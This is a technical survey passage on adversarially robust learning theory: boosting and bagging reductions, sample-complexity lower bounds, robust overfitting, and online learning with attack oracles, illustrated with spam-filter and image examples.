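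Neural networks that classify images don't divide the perturbation set so neatly. At the value of α that the algorithm uses, an input that 100 classifiers all get wrong has about 280,000 times the weight of one that they all get right. Such inputs may still be so rare that random changes to the pixels never produce one, even if together they hold most of the weight. An attack program may find one, but the oracle must also draw inputs in the right proportions and calculate the total weight. Montasser and colleagues specify what the oracle must do but don't construct one for a particular attacker. The oracle replaces only the list, so the number of rounds stays the same.

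### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

A cleverer reduction might manage with fewer calls, perhaps with a number that doesn't depend on |U| at all. Montasser and colleagues prove that no reduction can do this for every base learner. They construct perturbation sets for which any reduction needs at least

$$\frac{\log|U|}{\log(2/\varepsilon)}$$

calls to some base learner, where ε is the error that the base learner may make on each weighting it receives. The proof builds a learner that meets this requirement on every call and reveals as little as possible.

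Suppose each perturbation set has a million inputs and ε is 20 percent. The base learner has a fixed sequence of six classifiers. The first is wrong on 10 percent of the inputs in each set, chosen at random, and each later one corrects 90 percent of the previous one's errors. The classifiers therefore make 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 errors in each set. Whenever the reduction submits a weighting, the base learner returns the earliest classifier in the sequence whose error on that weighting is at most 20 percent.

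If the reduction put a lot of weight on the inputs that the next classifier gets wrong, the base learner would have to skip ahead. But the reduction doesn't have the correct labels of the altered inputs, so it can't find those errors. For any weighting, the next classifier's expected error is at most 10 percent, so by Markov's inequality its error is at most 20 percent with probability at least one half. There is therefore some chance that the base learner never advances by more than one step per call, which is enough to prove that the reduction fails for some choice of the correct labels.

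After six calls, each perturbation set can still contain one input that every classifier so far has misclassified. This matches the formula, since log(1,000,000)/log(10) = 6. For messages outside the training set, given the information available to the reduction, this input is equally likely to be an altered spam message or an altered legitimate one. The final classifier can therefore do no better than chance on it, and one mistake in a perturbation set makes the whole example count as an error. Montasser and colleagues put the resulting robust risk at a quarter or more.

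More data wouldn't help the reduction, because the theorem holds for up to |U|⁹/8 training examples. Restricting the base learner to simple classifiers wouldn't help either, because the classifiers in the sequence have VC dimension 1. The label of any input changes at most once along the sequence, so two inputs can receive at most three of the four possible pairs of labels. Earlier lower bounds for boosting already implied that a logarithmic number of calls is necessary, but only for a base learner whose outputs have a VC dimension that grows with |U|.

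With ε at 20 percent and |U| as large as in the image example, the formula gives 3,780 calls. Robust image classifiers may need fewer, because the theorem uses specially built perturbation sets and a base learner designed to be unhelpful, while changes to neighbouring pixels have a structure that a real learner might exploit. The lower bound does show that no proof covering every PAC learner and every attacker can remove log|U|, so a better bound for images would have to use some property of images or of the base learner.

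### Earlier reductions

*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) describes an earlier method than the 2020 algorithm for obtaining a robust classifier from an ordinary learner. The learner is an empirical risk minimizer (ERM), which returns the classifier in a class with the fewest errors on a given set of data. Like the 2020 algorithm, the method treats learning as a game between a learner and an attacker and raises the weight of perturbations that the latest classifier gets wrong. It outputs a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

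The two methods differ mainly in how they scale the weights. α-Boost rescales all the weights together, so an example that the classifiers keep getting wrong can end up with most of the total weight. Feige and colleagues rescale separately within each perturbation set, so every training example keeps an equal share of the weight and the attacker only decides how to divide that share among the example's perturbations.

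This makes the method usable without the realizability assumption. Even if the attacker can turn a spam message and a legitimate one into the same text, the two messages never hold more than their two shares of the weight, so the other examples still influence training. The mixture's error is provably within ε of the lowest error that any mixture from the class can guarantee on the attacked training set.

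Their bound requires at least 4n ln(k)/ε² calls for n training examples with k perturbations each. For 1,000 messages with a million perturbations each and ε = 0.1, this is about 5.5 million calls, compared with 374 rounds for one boosting run in the realizable setting. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of k, as in the 2020 reduction, but also in proportion to n. The data passed to the ERM can contain all nk perturbations, so the total work grows faster than k. The analysis covers only finite classes of classifiers.

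Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, extended the same algorithm to infinite classes with finite VC dimension. Their bound requires a number of training examples proportional to k log k. Since the number of calls is proportional to n log k, the number of calls grows as k log² k. For a million perturbations, a VC dimension of 10 and ε = 0.1, their formula without its constants gives about 14 billion training examples. The sample size in the 2020 reduction doesn't depend on the number of perturbations.

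The 2020 reduction by Montasser and colleagues also works with a weaker base learner. The learner only has to reach a weighted error of at most 1/3, and only on data that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. An ERM must find the best classifier in the class on any data set, including one that no classifier in the class fits perfectly, and training a neural network by gradient descent doesn't guarantee this.

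### What the base learner must be able to do

The base learner must reach an error of 1/3 on every weighting, so an algorithm that does well only on ordinary mail doesn't qualify. α-Boost keeps trying until the error is low enough, so with an unsuitable base learner it would run forever rather than return a classifier with a false guarantee, and the developer would notice. This safeguard depends on measuring the error over all the perturbations, because a classifier that passes on a selection of them may fail on the rest.

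The base learner's possible outputs must also form a class with finite VC dimension. This class may be much larger than the one being learned, but the size of each sample depends on its VC dimension and dual VC dimension. If an algorithm memorizes its sample and labels everything else "legitimate", its possible outputs don't have finite VC dimension, and boosting it could produce a vote that is right on every listed perturbation but useless on new messages.

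Finally, the theorem assumes the realizable setting. If the best available classifier leaves 2 percent of examples open to attack, the theorem gives no guarantee, even though a robust risk of 3 percent might be acceptable. Montasser and colleagues describe two ways to remove the assumption, but one takes time exponential in the VC dimension of the base learner's outputs, and the other makes the number of training examples depend on |U| again.

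The reduction also requires knowing the perturbation sets of the training examples. Learning from an attack program alone requires a stronger base learner.

### Tasks with no efficient reduction

These conditions exclude some algorithms that seem good by ordinary standards. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task that is easy to learn, has a robust classifier and needs few examples, but for which a large family of algorithms needs an exponential amount of work to learn a robust classifier.

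The construction starts with two kinds of random data in d dimensions. In most directions, both follow the same bell curve. In a small set of hidden directions, each kind has its own distribution. These two distributions are concentrated on well-separated values, but both match the bell curve in mean, variance and many higher moments. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can tell the two kinds apart, even after moderate changes to the data, but to anyone else they look the same.

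The researchers then add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one kind of data and a small number ρ for the other. This coordinate reveals the label, so a simple linear classifier is right every time. But an attacker who can move points by more than ρ can erase the difference, so the classifier must find the hidden directions instead. It is as if every spam message in the training data carried a tag that the sender could delete.

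The proof covers algorithms that learn from statistical queries, which ask for the average of some function over the data and receive an approximate answer. These include logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d to learn a robust classifier, even if the answers are extremely precise. With unlimited computing time, a number of examples proportional to d would be enough, so the obstacle is computation.

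A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), gives a version that doesn't depend on the type of algorithm. The learner must distinguish truly random strings of bits from the output of a generator built on the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can do this quickly, even after an attacker makes changes comparable in size to the strings. Without the primes, no fast algorithm does appreciably better than guessing, assuming that the quadratic residuosity problem, a standard basis for cryptographic systems, is hard. An extra coordinate again reveals the label, which makes the task easy when there is no attacker.

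These results are compatible with the 2020 theorem because their easy learner is not a PAC learner for a class that contains the robust classifier. It works on the original data, where the extra coordinate reveals the label. The enlarged training set also contains inputs on which the attacker has erased that coordinate. If the booster puts all the weight on those inputs, with half on each label, a classifier that reads only the extra coordinate has an error of ½. α-Boost then calls the learner repeatedly without getting a better classifier. A base learner that could return one would have to solve the hard problem itself.

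A developer therefore can't conclude from high accuracy on ordinary data that boosting will produce a robust classifier in a reasonable time. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn wrote that the most important open question for their thesis was whether a similar result holds for natural data, and noted that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

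## Does fixing the training counterexamples protect new examples?

Fixing every training counterexample doesn't always protect new examples if the learner returns a single classifier. Some classes of VC dimension 1 contain classifiers that withstand every attack on their training examples but fail on a large share of new ones, and collecting more data doesn't help. A majority vote among classifiers from the same class avoids this failure. Two papers from August and September 2026 prove that such a vote needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

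In ordinary learning, if a class has finite VC dimension and the training set is large enough, every classifier in the class has nearly the same error rate on the training data as on new data. A learner can therefore pick any classifier in the class that makes no training mistakes. But under the same conditions, a classifier's robust error rate on the training data can be far from its robust error rate on new data.

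### Filters with blind spots

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* proves this with a construction that also works for spam. The spam example has six spam messages, each with its own permitted versions, and fifteen filters, one for each pair of messages. Each filter misses one version of each message in its pair and catches everything else. No two filters miss the same version.

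The spammer sends only four of the six messages, all equally often, and the learner doesn't know which four. One filter has both of its blind spots in the two messages that are never sent, so its robust risk is zero and the realizable setting holds. Suppose the training set contains two of the four messages. Six filters have no blind spot in either, so none of them has a training counterexample, and the learner can't use the data to choose among them. Whichever filter the learner picks, on average one of the filter's two blind spots is in a message the spammer sends, so the attacker succeeds on an average of one in four messages sent.

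The general version has 3m messages, of which 2m arrive, and each filter has m blind spots. After m training examples, the average robust risk is still at least 1/4. For at least one choice of the 2m messages, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof extends this result to every sample size with a single class by combining one such collection of messages and filters for each m, and making the filters from each collection fail on the messages of all the others.

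The class is simple by the usual measure. Its VC dimension is 1, because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If one filter misses both inputs, every other filter catches both, so none misses just one. Otherwise, no filter misses both. But a filter can be open to attack on any m of the 3m messages, and the VC dimension doesn't measure this kind of complexity.

A learner is proper if it must return a member of the class. The theorem rules out every proper learner for this class, including the robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which returns the classifier with the fewest training examples open to attack. Adversarial training approximates RERM.

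The construction needs enormous perturbation sets because every filter must have its own blind spots. With six messages, five versions of each are enough. With 3,000 messages and 1,000 training examples, the number of versions per message has more than 800 digits. If no message has more than k versions, a single call to RERM is enough, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly with d log k. Montasser credits this result to Attias and colleagues. For a million versions, the natural logarithm of k is only about 14, so the owner of a spam filter could compensate with more data. For the CIFAR10 images and the attacker discussed earlier, the logarithm is about 8,700.

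### Robust overfitting in neural networks

Neural networks show a similar gap between training and test examples. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran adversarial training well past the usual stopping point. Attacks on the test images began to succeed more often, even as attacks on the training images continued to succeed less often. They called this robust overfitting.

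| Images | Lowest test error under attack during training | Test error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Ordinary training of large networks rarely does this kind of damage, and developers often train for as long as they can. On CIFAR10, the network performed best shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and got worse from then on. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, several ways of altering the training images, and networks of different sizes. None of these worked significantly better than stopping early, although adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a better network. With early stopping, the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues matched TRADES, a 2019 method that had seemed a substantial advance.

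Recent papers still report robust overfitting, in which robustness on new examples declines as training continues. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR10 for 200 passes through the data and got the best result under attack at the 108th pass. They attribute the later decline to the network losing features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck", so late in training the network lowers its remaining training loss by relying on them less. Labels that give some credit to similar classes reduce the effect. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and averaging a network's weights only partly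 relieve.

The blind-spot theorem may not explain the experimental results. It concerns a learner that finds every training counterexample, whereas adversarial training relies on an imperfect search. The theorem also doesn't imply that a network should get worse as training continues. The 2019 paper left open whether there is a practically interesting class of neural networks on which every proper learner fails. But the theorem and the experiments both show that a low rate of successful attacks on the training set is weak evidence about new inputs. In the experiments, networks with fewer training counterexamples even did worse on the test images.

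### Why a vote does better

In the six-message example, no version of a message fools more than one filter, so the majority vote of any three different filters withstands every attack. (Labelling everything as spam would also work here, but only because the example contains no legitimate mail.)

Montasser shows that something similar holds for every class of VC dimension d. Let f_S be the classifier that RERM returns for a random training set S of n examples. The robust risk of a single such classifier, averaged over training sets, is

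$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f_S(z)\ne y\}\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the attacker can fool f_S on x and 0 otherwise. For some classes this average never approaches zero. A vote over all possible training sets depends on a different quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{z\in U(x)} \Pr_{S}\left[f_S(z)\ne y\right]\right],$$

which is at most of order d/n, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. In the first expression, the attacker picks z after learning which classifier came out of training. In the second, one z has to work against the whole collection.

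To see why the second quantity is small, suppose the attacker had to choose one altered version φ(x) of every message before the learner drew the training set. Robust learning would then reduce to ordinary learning on the altered messages, with a class whose VC dimension is still at most d. RERM gets every version of its training messages right, including the chosen ones, so the ordinary theory guarantees an error of order d/n. This argument covers the worst attack on the vote, because the version of a message that fools the largest share of possible classifiers doesn't depend on which training set the learner drew.

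### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

The 2019 proof that votes work on new data uses a different argument, called sample compression. If a classifier is right on a large training set, and a few of the training examples are enough to reconstruct it exactly, the other examples serve as a test that it has passed.

This is why the 2020 reduction wraps an outer boosting run around ZeroRobustLoss. In the 2019 version, each round draws a number of altered inputs proportional to d, replaces each with the original example it came from, and passes those originals to RERM. RERM returns a classifier that is right on every version of these examples, including the drawn inputs. For a suitable draw, ordinary learning theory then guarantees a weighted error below 1/3 on the whole enlarged set, as boosting requires. Each voter is therefore determined by a few original examples.

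Hundreds or thousands of rounds would still involve too many examples, so the algorithm reduces the vote to a number of voters proportional to the dual VC dimension d*. For thresholds on a line, d* is 1 because two thresholds can't produce all four patterns of outputs, since no score is above the higher one and below the lower one. For linear classifiers, d* grows in proportion to d. In general, it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

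The thinned vote depends on k training examples, where k is of order d·d*. Suppose someone fixes k positions in a training set of m examples and rebuilds the classifier from the examples in those positions. The other m − k examples had no influence on it. If its robust risk exceeds ε, the chance that none of them has a counterexample is less than (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are m^k ways to choose the positions, so the chance that any choice produces a bad classifier that passes the test is at most m^k e^(−ε(m−k)). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound in the 2019 paper: with probability at least 1 − δ, a vote that leaves no training counterexample has

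$$\text{robust risk}\;\le\;\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

With k = 100 and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 9.3 percent for 10,000 training examples and 1.2 percent for 100,000. Without thinning, k would grow with the number of boosting rounds. The roughly 976,000 rounds in the CIFAR10 calculation would make k larger than the 50,000 available images, so the bound would be useless.

Making the voters depend on original examples rather than altered inputs also keeps log|U| out of the bound, because k altered inputs could be chosen in (m|U|)^k ways. The 2019 proof covers even infinite perturbation sets, because RERM can return only finitely many classifiers from small subsets of the training set. The booster can therefore treat two altered inputs as the same if all of those classifiers label them alike.

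The argument's weakness is its dependence on the dual VC dimension, d*. When d* is exponential in d, so is the number of examples required. The algorithm is also slow because, according to Montasser, it makes on the order of n^d calls to RERM.

### Bagging and the number of calls to RERM

Montasser's August 2026 algorithm is simpler. For each voter, it picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the training set, and calls RERM on them. It repeats this a number of times of order d* + log(1/δ) and takes the majority vote. In the realizable setting, the robust risk is then at most of order

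$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The dual VC dimension now affects only the number of calls: by the thinning lemma, that many resamples can stand in for all the possible ones.

Montasser proves that for some classes, robust learning can fail with d* − 1 calls to RERM, whatever the algorithm does with the classifiers it gets back. In ordinary learning, by contrast, three calls to an empirical risk minimizer and a majority vote are enough for an optimal learner.

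The simplest case has d = 1 and d* = 3. Every input has a default label, and at most one of the many classifiers in the class gives it the opposite label. The default label is always correct, and the classifier that the learner needs to match assigns the default label to every input the attacker may use.

Suppose two calls have returned f₁ and f₂. One input has the default label "spam", and only f₁ deviates from it. Another has the default label "legitimate", and only f₂ deviates. On both inputs, f₁ outputs "legitimate" and f₂ outputs "spam", so the learner can't tell the inputs apart, although their correct labels are opposite. A third classifier would break the tie by giving the default label on both, because at most one of the three can deviate on any input.

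For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can deviate on the same input. The d* − 1 classifiers that the learner has received then split into two halves of 2^d − 1 each, so the same argument works. Training data don't help, because the construction shuffles the roles of the inputs separately in each of very many blocks, and a new message usually belongs to a block that the training set doesn't cover. With probability at least 1/3, the learner has a robust risk above 1/5.

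The theorem allows any number of training examples, but the construction grows with that number. The theorem also applies only to learners that must learn about the class by calling RERM. For d = 10, it shows that 2,046 calls may not be enough for the worst class, while linear classifiers of the same VC dimension need far fewer.

### At most 60d errors

In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same error rate with a different resampling scheme, binomial bagging, and a proof that uses little more than counting. Binomial bagging keeps or drops each training example by a coin toss, then calls RERM on the examples kept. The exact version calls RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the m training examples and takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

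The proof leaves out each of the m examples in turn, forms the vote from the rest, and checks whether the attacker can fool that vote on the left-out example. The attacker can do so for at most 60d of the examples, however large m is.

Suppose the attacker can fool the vote of blind-spot filters on a removed message i with some version z. RERM must then return a filter that misses z for at least half of the subsets without i, and so for at least a quarter of all subsets. Only one filter misses z, so it is the same filter each time, and at most four filters can be that common. If such a filter misses versions of r removed messages, RERM can return it only for subsets that lack all r of them, because it would otherwise have avoided the blind spot. Only a share 2^(−r) of the subsets lack r particular messages, and this share must be at least a quarter, so r is at most 2. With at most four such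 filters, the vote fails on at most eight removed messages, even if the training set contains a million.

In other classes, many classifiers may be wrong on the same version, so the general proof counts patterns of errors instead of individual classifiers. Let q be the number of removed examples on which the vote fails, and let z₁, …, z_q be inputs that it misclassifies.

Each z_i again fools the classifiers from at least a quarter of all subsets, so the average classifier is wrong on at least q/4 of these inputs. Since there are only q inputs, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce a classifier that is wrong on q/5 or more. If the share were smaller, the average would be below q/16 + (15/16)(q/5) = q/4.

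A classifier's error pattern is the set of the q inputs it gets wrong. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most M ≤ (eq/d)^d different error patterns when q ≥ d, and this bound grows only polynomially in q. At least 2^m/16 subsets produce a pattern with q/5 or more errors, so at least one such pattern comes from 2^m/(16M) or more subsets.

But a subset can produce this pattern only if it lacks every example on which the pattern has an error, since RERM is right on all versions of the examples it receives. At most 2^(m−q/5) subsets lack that many particular examples. Combining the two counts gives

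$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16M\;\le\;16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and soon overtakes the right. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, so q must be below 60. The same calculation gives q ≤ 60d for every d.

A removed example can stand in for a new one, because all the examples come from the same source and their order is random. The expected robust risk of a vote trained on m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. For d = 10 and 10,000 examples, that is 6 percent. The proof doesn't depend on the number of permitted versions, so it also holds for infinite perturbation sets. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability and not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from training sets of many different lengths. For each length, it is enough to run RERM on a random selection of order d* + log(m/δ)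 subsets instead of all 2^m.

No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for every perturbation set. If the attacker can't change anything, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning, for which this rate is known to be the best possible. In this worst-case sense, robust learning requires no more examples than ordinary learning.

*Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple kinds of data. In one known example, the data form two bell-shaped clouds in p dimensions. A fixed number of examples is enough to classify ordinary points, but robust classification needs a number that grows at least as fast as √p/log p. This is consistent with the VC bound, because the bound has to hold for the hardest data, while the clouds are unusually easy for an ordinary learner. A developer whose ordinary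 classifier learned from few examples may still need much more data to make it robust.

### When no classifier is perfect

The agnostic setting drops the assumption that some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. The learner instead aims for a robust risk close to R*, the lowest of any classifier in the class. If the best spam filter in the class can be fooled on 2 percent of messages, the learner succeeds by getting close to 2 percent.

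The 2019 solution uses RERM to find the largest group of training examples that one classifier can protect completely, then discards the other examples and boosts on that group. Montasser uses the same reduction with the bagging algorithm as the weak learner, so the agnostic version still depends on boosting. The excess over R* is of order √(d log²(n)/n), ignoring the confidence term.

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the reduction. A plain majority vote isn't accurate enough here, because it can fail up to twice as often as its members do on average. That does no harm when the average failure rate is close to zero, but it could turn 2 percent into 4. Their algorithm instead labels an input as spam when the share of classifiers that do so exceeds a threshold, which it chooses using a separate third of the data.

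The proof also has to change, because RERM may now be wrong even on examples it trained on. It compares the errors on examples that a subset contains with those on examples it lacks. On the examples in the subset, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full training set does. The VC dimension limits how much worse the result can be on the others. The final excess is of order

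$$\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The excess shrinks as R* does. With R* = 2 percent, d = 10 and 10,000 examples, and without the constants and confidence terms, this formula gives an excess of about half a percentage point, while Montasser's gives 29 points. The constants could change both figures considerably, but the difference shows how much the older reduction may lose.

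Both methods need a way to run RERM when no perfect classifier exists. ZeroRobustLoss can't provide one, because its weak learner may never reach the required error of 1/3. The agnostic results therefore don't help a developer who has only an ordinary learning algorithm.

### What is left for boosting

Boosting is still useful in the realizable setting because bagging needs an RERM, and ZeroRobustLoss uses boosting to build one from a non-robust learner. The outer boosting run is sequential and no longer has a theoretical advantage, since bagging has the better sample bound.

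Replacing the outer run with bagging doesn't give the full improvement, however. What follows is the present author's own derivation, which combines Montasser's theorem with the properties of ZeroRobustLoss that Montasser and colleagues proved in 2020. Let d and d* now describe the classifiers that the base learner can return. ZeroRobustLoss returns votes among a number of these classifiers of order d*, and such votes form a richer class. Its VC dimension is at most of order d·d*·log d*, and its dual VC dimension at most of order d*·log d*. Putting these values into the bagging theorem gives a sufficient number of training examples of order

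$$\frac{d\,d^*\log d^*+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The 2020 bound is of order d·d*²·log²d*/ε, times another logarithm. Bagging therefore saves a factor of about d*·log d*, but the number of examples still isn't linear in d, whereas it would be with an RERM for the original class. For linear classifiers, it grows roughly as d² log d instead of d³ log² d. The remaining factor may come from the way the proof bounds the complexity of votes, and a better analysis might remove it. The derivation also requires the developer to fix the random numbers that ZeroRobustLoss uses before looking at the training set, because Montasser's theorem assumes that RERM always returns the same classifier for the same data.

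Whether bagging makes more calls to the base learner than the 2020 algorithm depends on d*. Bagging runs ZeroRobustLoss on the order of d*·log d* + log(1/δ) times, and each run makes on the order of log m + log|U| calls. The 2020 algorithm makes on the order of (log m + log|U|)² calls. For 1,000 messages with a million versions each, log m + log|U| is about 21. If d* is 100, bagging makes about 22 times as many calls as the 2020 algorithm, ignoring constants and confidence terms. The runs can be done in parallel, though, so bagging takes only as long as one run of ZeroRobustLoss.

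For the CIFAR10 attacker, log m + log|U| is about 8,700, so bagging would need fewer calls if d* were below about 1,200. For large neural networks, d* is probably far higher. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest a more practical experiment that replaces RERM with adversarial training and combines networks trained on different random halves of the data into the final classifier. They leave open whether this would reduce robust overfitting.

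## How many counterexamples are needed when the attacker's options are unknown?

If a developer can't list the attacker's options and has only a program that finds counterexamples, the number needed depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers. A spam filter with 1,024 possible thresholds needs at most ten counterexamples. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite number is enough in the worst case, although both classes have a VC dimension of 1.

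A perfect attack oracle is a program that takes a classifier and a labelled example (x, y), and either returns an input in the perturbation set U(x) that the classifier labels wrongly or certifies that none exists. In their 2021 paper, Montasser and colleagues motivate it with perturbation sets that are hard to write down, such as all images that a person couldn't tell from the original. A developer who fears several kinds of attack can build an oracle for each and call them in turn. Building even one is difficult, because the developer still has to encode the perturbation set in it, and certifying that no counterexample exists is generally intractable.

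### Why an ordinary learner is not enough

The 2020 reduction needed only a PAC learner, but it worked through a list of every permitted input. Without the list, a learner may need about |U| oracle calls, even with an empirical risk minimizer (ERM). Montasser and colleagues show this with a training set of two messages, one legitimate and one spam. Of the 2k other messages, half are permitted versions of the legitimate message and half of the spam, but the learner doesn't know which are which.

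Each call to the oracle settles the label of at most one of these messages. If the learner's classifier labels some unsettled messages spam, the oracle can return one of them as a version of the legitimate message. If the classifier labels all of them legitimate, the oracle can certify it on the legitimate message, but the certification would be correct however the messages were divided. After k − 1 calls, at least one version of each message is still unsettled, and the learner has to guess.

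The ERM doesn't help. It uses thresholds on a hidden ranking that puts all versions of the legitimate message before all versions of the spam, and it returns the lowest threshold that fits the labels known so far. If the ranking follows the order in which the oracle revealed the legitimate versions, this threshold labels those versions correctly and everything else as spam, so the learner gains no information from it. With a million versions of each message, the learner needs about a million calls.

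This argument requires the learner to train the ERM only on labels it has confirmed, which the published proof sketch doesn't state. Otherwise, the learner could train the ERM on pairs of messages with made-up labels, one legitimate and one spam, and see which pairs a threshold can fit. That would reveal the whole ranking, and a binary search would then need only a few oracle calls.

### Online learners and the Littlestone dimension

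A PAC learner's guarantee covers random examples from a fixed distribution, but the oracle picks each counterexample after seeing the current classifier. An online learner updates after each example, and its guarantee covers this case. Its mistake bound M is the most mistakes it can make on any sequence of examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly.

Angluin's online learner predicts by a majority vote of the remaining candidates. With 1,024 candidate thresholds, it makes at most ten mistakes.

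No online learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes. An opponent can present the score in the middle of the surviving thresholds and declare the learner wrong, whatever it predicts. Half of the thresholds agree with the opponent, who can repeat this ten times before only one is left. The Littlestone dimension L is the number of mistakes an opponent can force in this way for any class of classifiers. It is defined using complete binary trees that have an input at each branching point and a label on each branch. L is the depth of the deepest such tree in which, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in the class gives all the labels along it. L is infinite for thresholds on a continuous scale, because there is always another score between any two.

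In 1987 Nick Littlestone gave the Standard Optimal Algorithm, a learner that makes at most L mistakes. For each new input, it splits the surviving classifiers by the label they give and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension L, because the input would then be the top of a tree of depth L + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving classifiers, which can happen at most L times. The algorithm is usually impractical because it has to compute Littlestone dimensions at every step.

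### CycleRobust

The simplest algorithm in the 2021 paper, CycleRobust, feeds the oracle's counterexamples to an online learner:

1. Start with an empty list of counterexamples and the online learner's initial classifier.
2. Go through the training examples in order. For each one, ask the oracle whether the current classifier withstands every attack on it.
3. If the oracle returns a counterexample z, add z to the list with the example's original label, update the online learner, and continue with the next training example.
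4. If the pass produced any counterexamples, start another.
5. After a pass without counterexamples, return the classifier.

Suppose the threshold filter has the same four training messages as before: legitimate ones with scores 1.0 and 3.9, and spam with scores 6.1 and 9.0. An attacker can again move scores by up to 1 in steps of 0.1, but the learner doesn't know this. It has 1,024 candidate thresholds, from 0.05 to 102.35, and uses their majority vote, which is itself a threshold. The oracle returns the counterexample closest to the current threshold, which reveals as little as possible.

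| Pass | Message | Current threshold | Counterexample | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spam, 6.1 | 51.25 | 7.1 | 71 |
| 2 | Legitimate, 3.9 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 35 |
| 2 | Spam, 6.1 | 5.35 | 5.3 | 17 |
| 3 | Legitimate, 3.9 | 4.45 | 4.5 | 8 |

The next threshold, 4.95, withstands every attack, and the fourth pass confirms this. The whole run uses four counterexamples and 16 oracle calls.

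In the realizable setting, some classifier in the class gives every counterexample its listed label. Each counterexample is therefore an ordinary mistake by the online learner, and an optimal learner makes at most L mistakes. Every pass but the last contains at least one mistake, so there are at most L + 1 passes over the m training examples, and at most m(L + 1) calls. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets, which can even be infinite.

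The same limit on mistakes protects new examples. The final classifier depends only on the k ≤ L training examples that produced counterexamples. Removing any of the others would change nothing, provided that the online learner updates only after mistakes and the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. To use this, the proof divides the training set into 2k equal blocks. The k examples that matter lie in at most k of the blocks, so running CycleRobust on those blocks alone gives the same classifier, and the other half of the data is a test that it has passed. There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k blocks from 2k, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

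$$\text{robust risk}\;\le\;\frac{2}{m-2k}\left(k\ln 4+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

For k = 10, 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, this bound is 3.4 percent. The 2019 compression bound gives 7.3 percent, because it must allow for m^k choices of individual examples. CycleRobust needs on the order of (L + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

### Stopping at a classifier that survives

A developer with a steady supply of new examples doesn't need to go back over old ones. Montasser and colleagues had described this simpler method in 2020. The learner attacks its current classifier on one new example after another and updates it whenever the oracle finds a counterexample. It stops when a classifier has withstood

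$$r=\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac M\delta$$

attacks in a row, where M is the online learner's mistake bound.

A classifier with robust risk above ε withstands the attack on a random new example with probability less than 1 − ε. It withstands the attack on r examples in a row with probability at most (1 − ε)^r ≤ e^(−εr), which equals δ/M when r = (1/ε) ln(M/δ). The learner goes through at most M + 1 classifiers, so the chance that it returns such a classifier is about δ. The paper bounds the number of examples and the number of oracle calls by 2(M/ε) ln(M/δ).

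Suppose a filter checks 20 yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it contains a link, and blocks the message as spam if it has any feature on a list (an OR function). The learner starts with all 20 features on its list. When the oracle finds a version of a legitimate message that the filter blocks, the learner deletes every feature present in that version. It never deletes a feature that belongs on the list, because no permitted version of a legitimate message has one. The learner deletes at least one feature after each mistake, so it makes at most 20 mistakes, and M = 20.

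With ε = δ = 0.05, a classifier has to withstand about 120 attacks in a row, and the bound is about 4,800 calls. A direct count gives at most about 2,500, since 21 classifiers each face at most 120 attacks. CycleRobust would need about 1,270 examples for the same guarantee, but it may go over them 21 times, so its general bound is nearly 27,000 calls.

### Fewer examples at the cost of more calls

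Both methods need more examples as the Littlestone dimension grows, even if the VC dimension doesn't. For example, a class of a billion thresholds has a Littlestone dimension of 29 and a VC dimension of 1. The number of examples needed by RLUA, the second algorithm in the 2021 paper, depends only on the VC dimension d, the dual VC dimension d*, and the usual ε and δ.

RLUA is modeled on the 2019 boosting algorithm, which required knowledge of the perturbation sets. It first runs CycleRobust on every training subset of a certain size, which depends on the VC dimension of the online learner's classifiers. This gives a large collection of classifiers, each with no counterexamples on its own subset.

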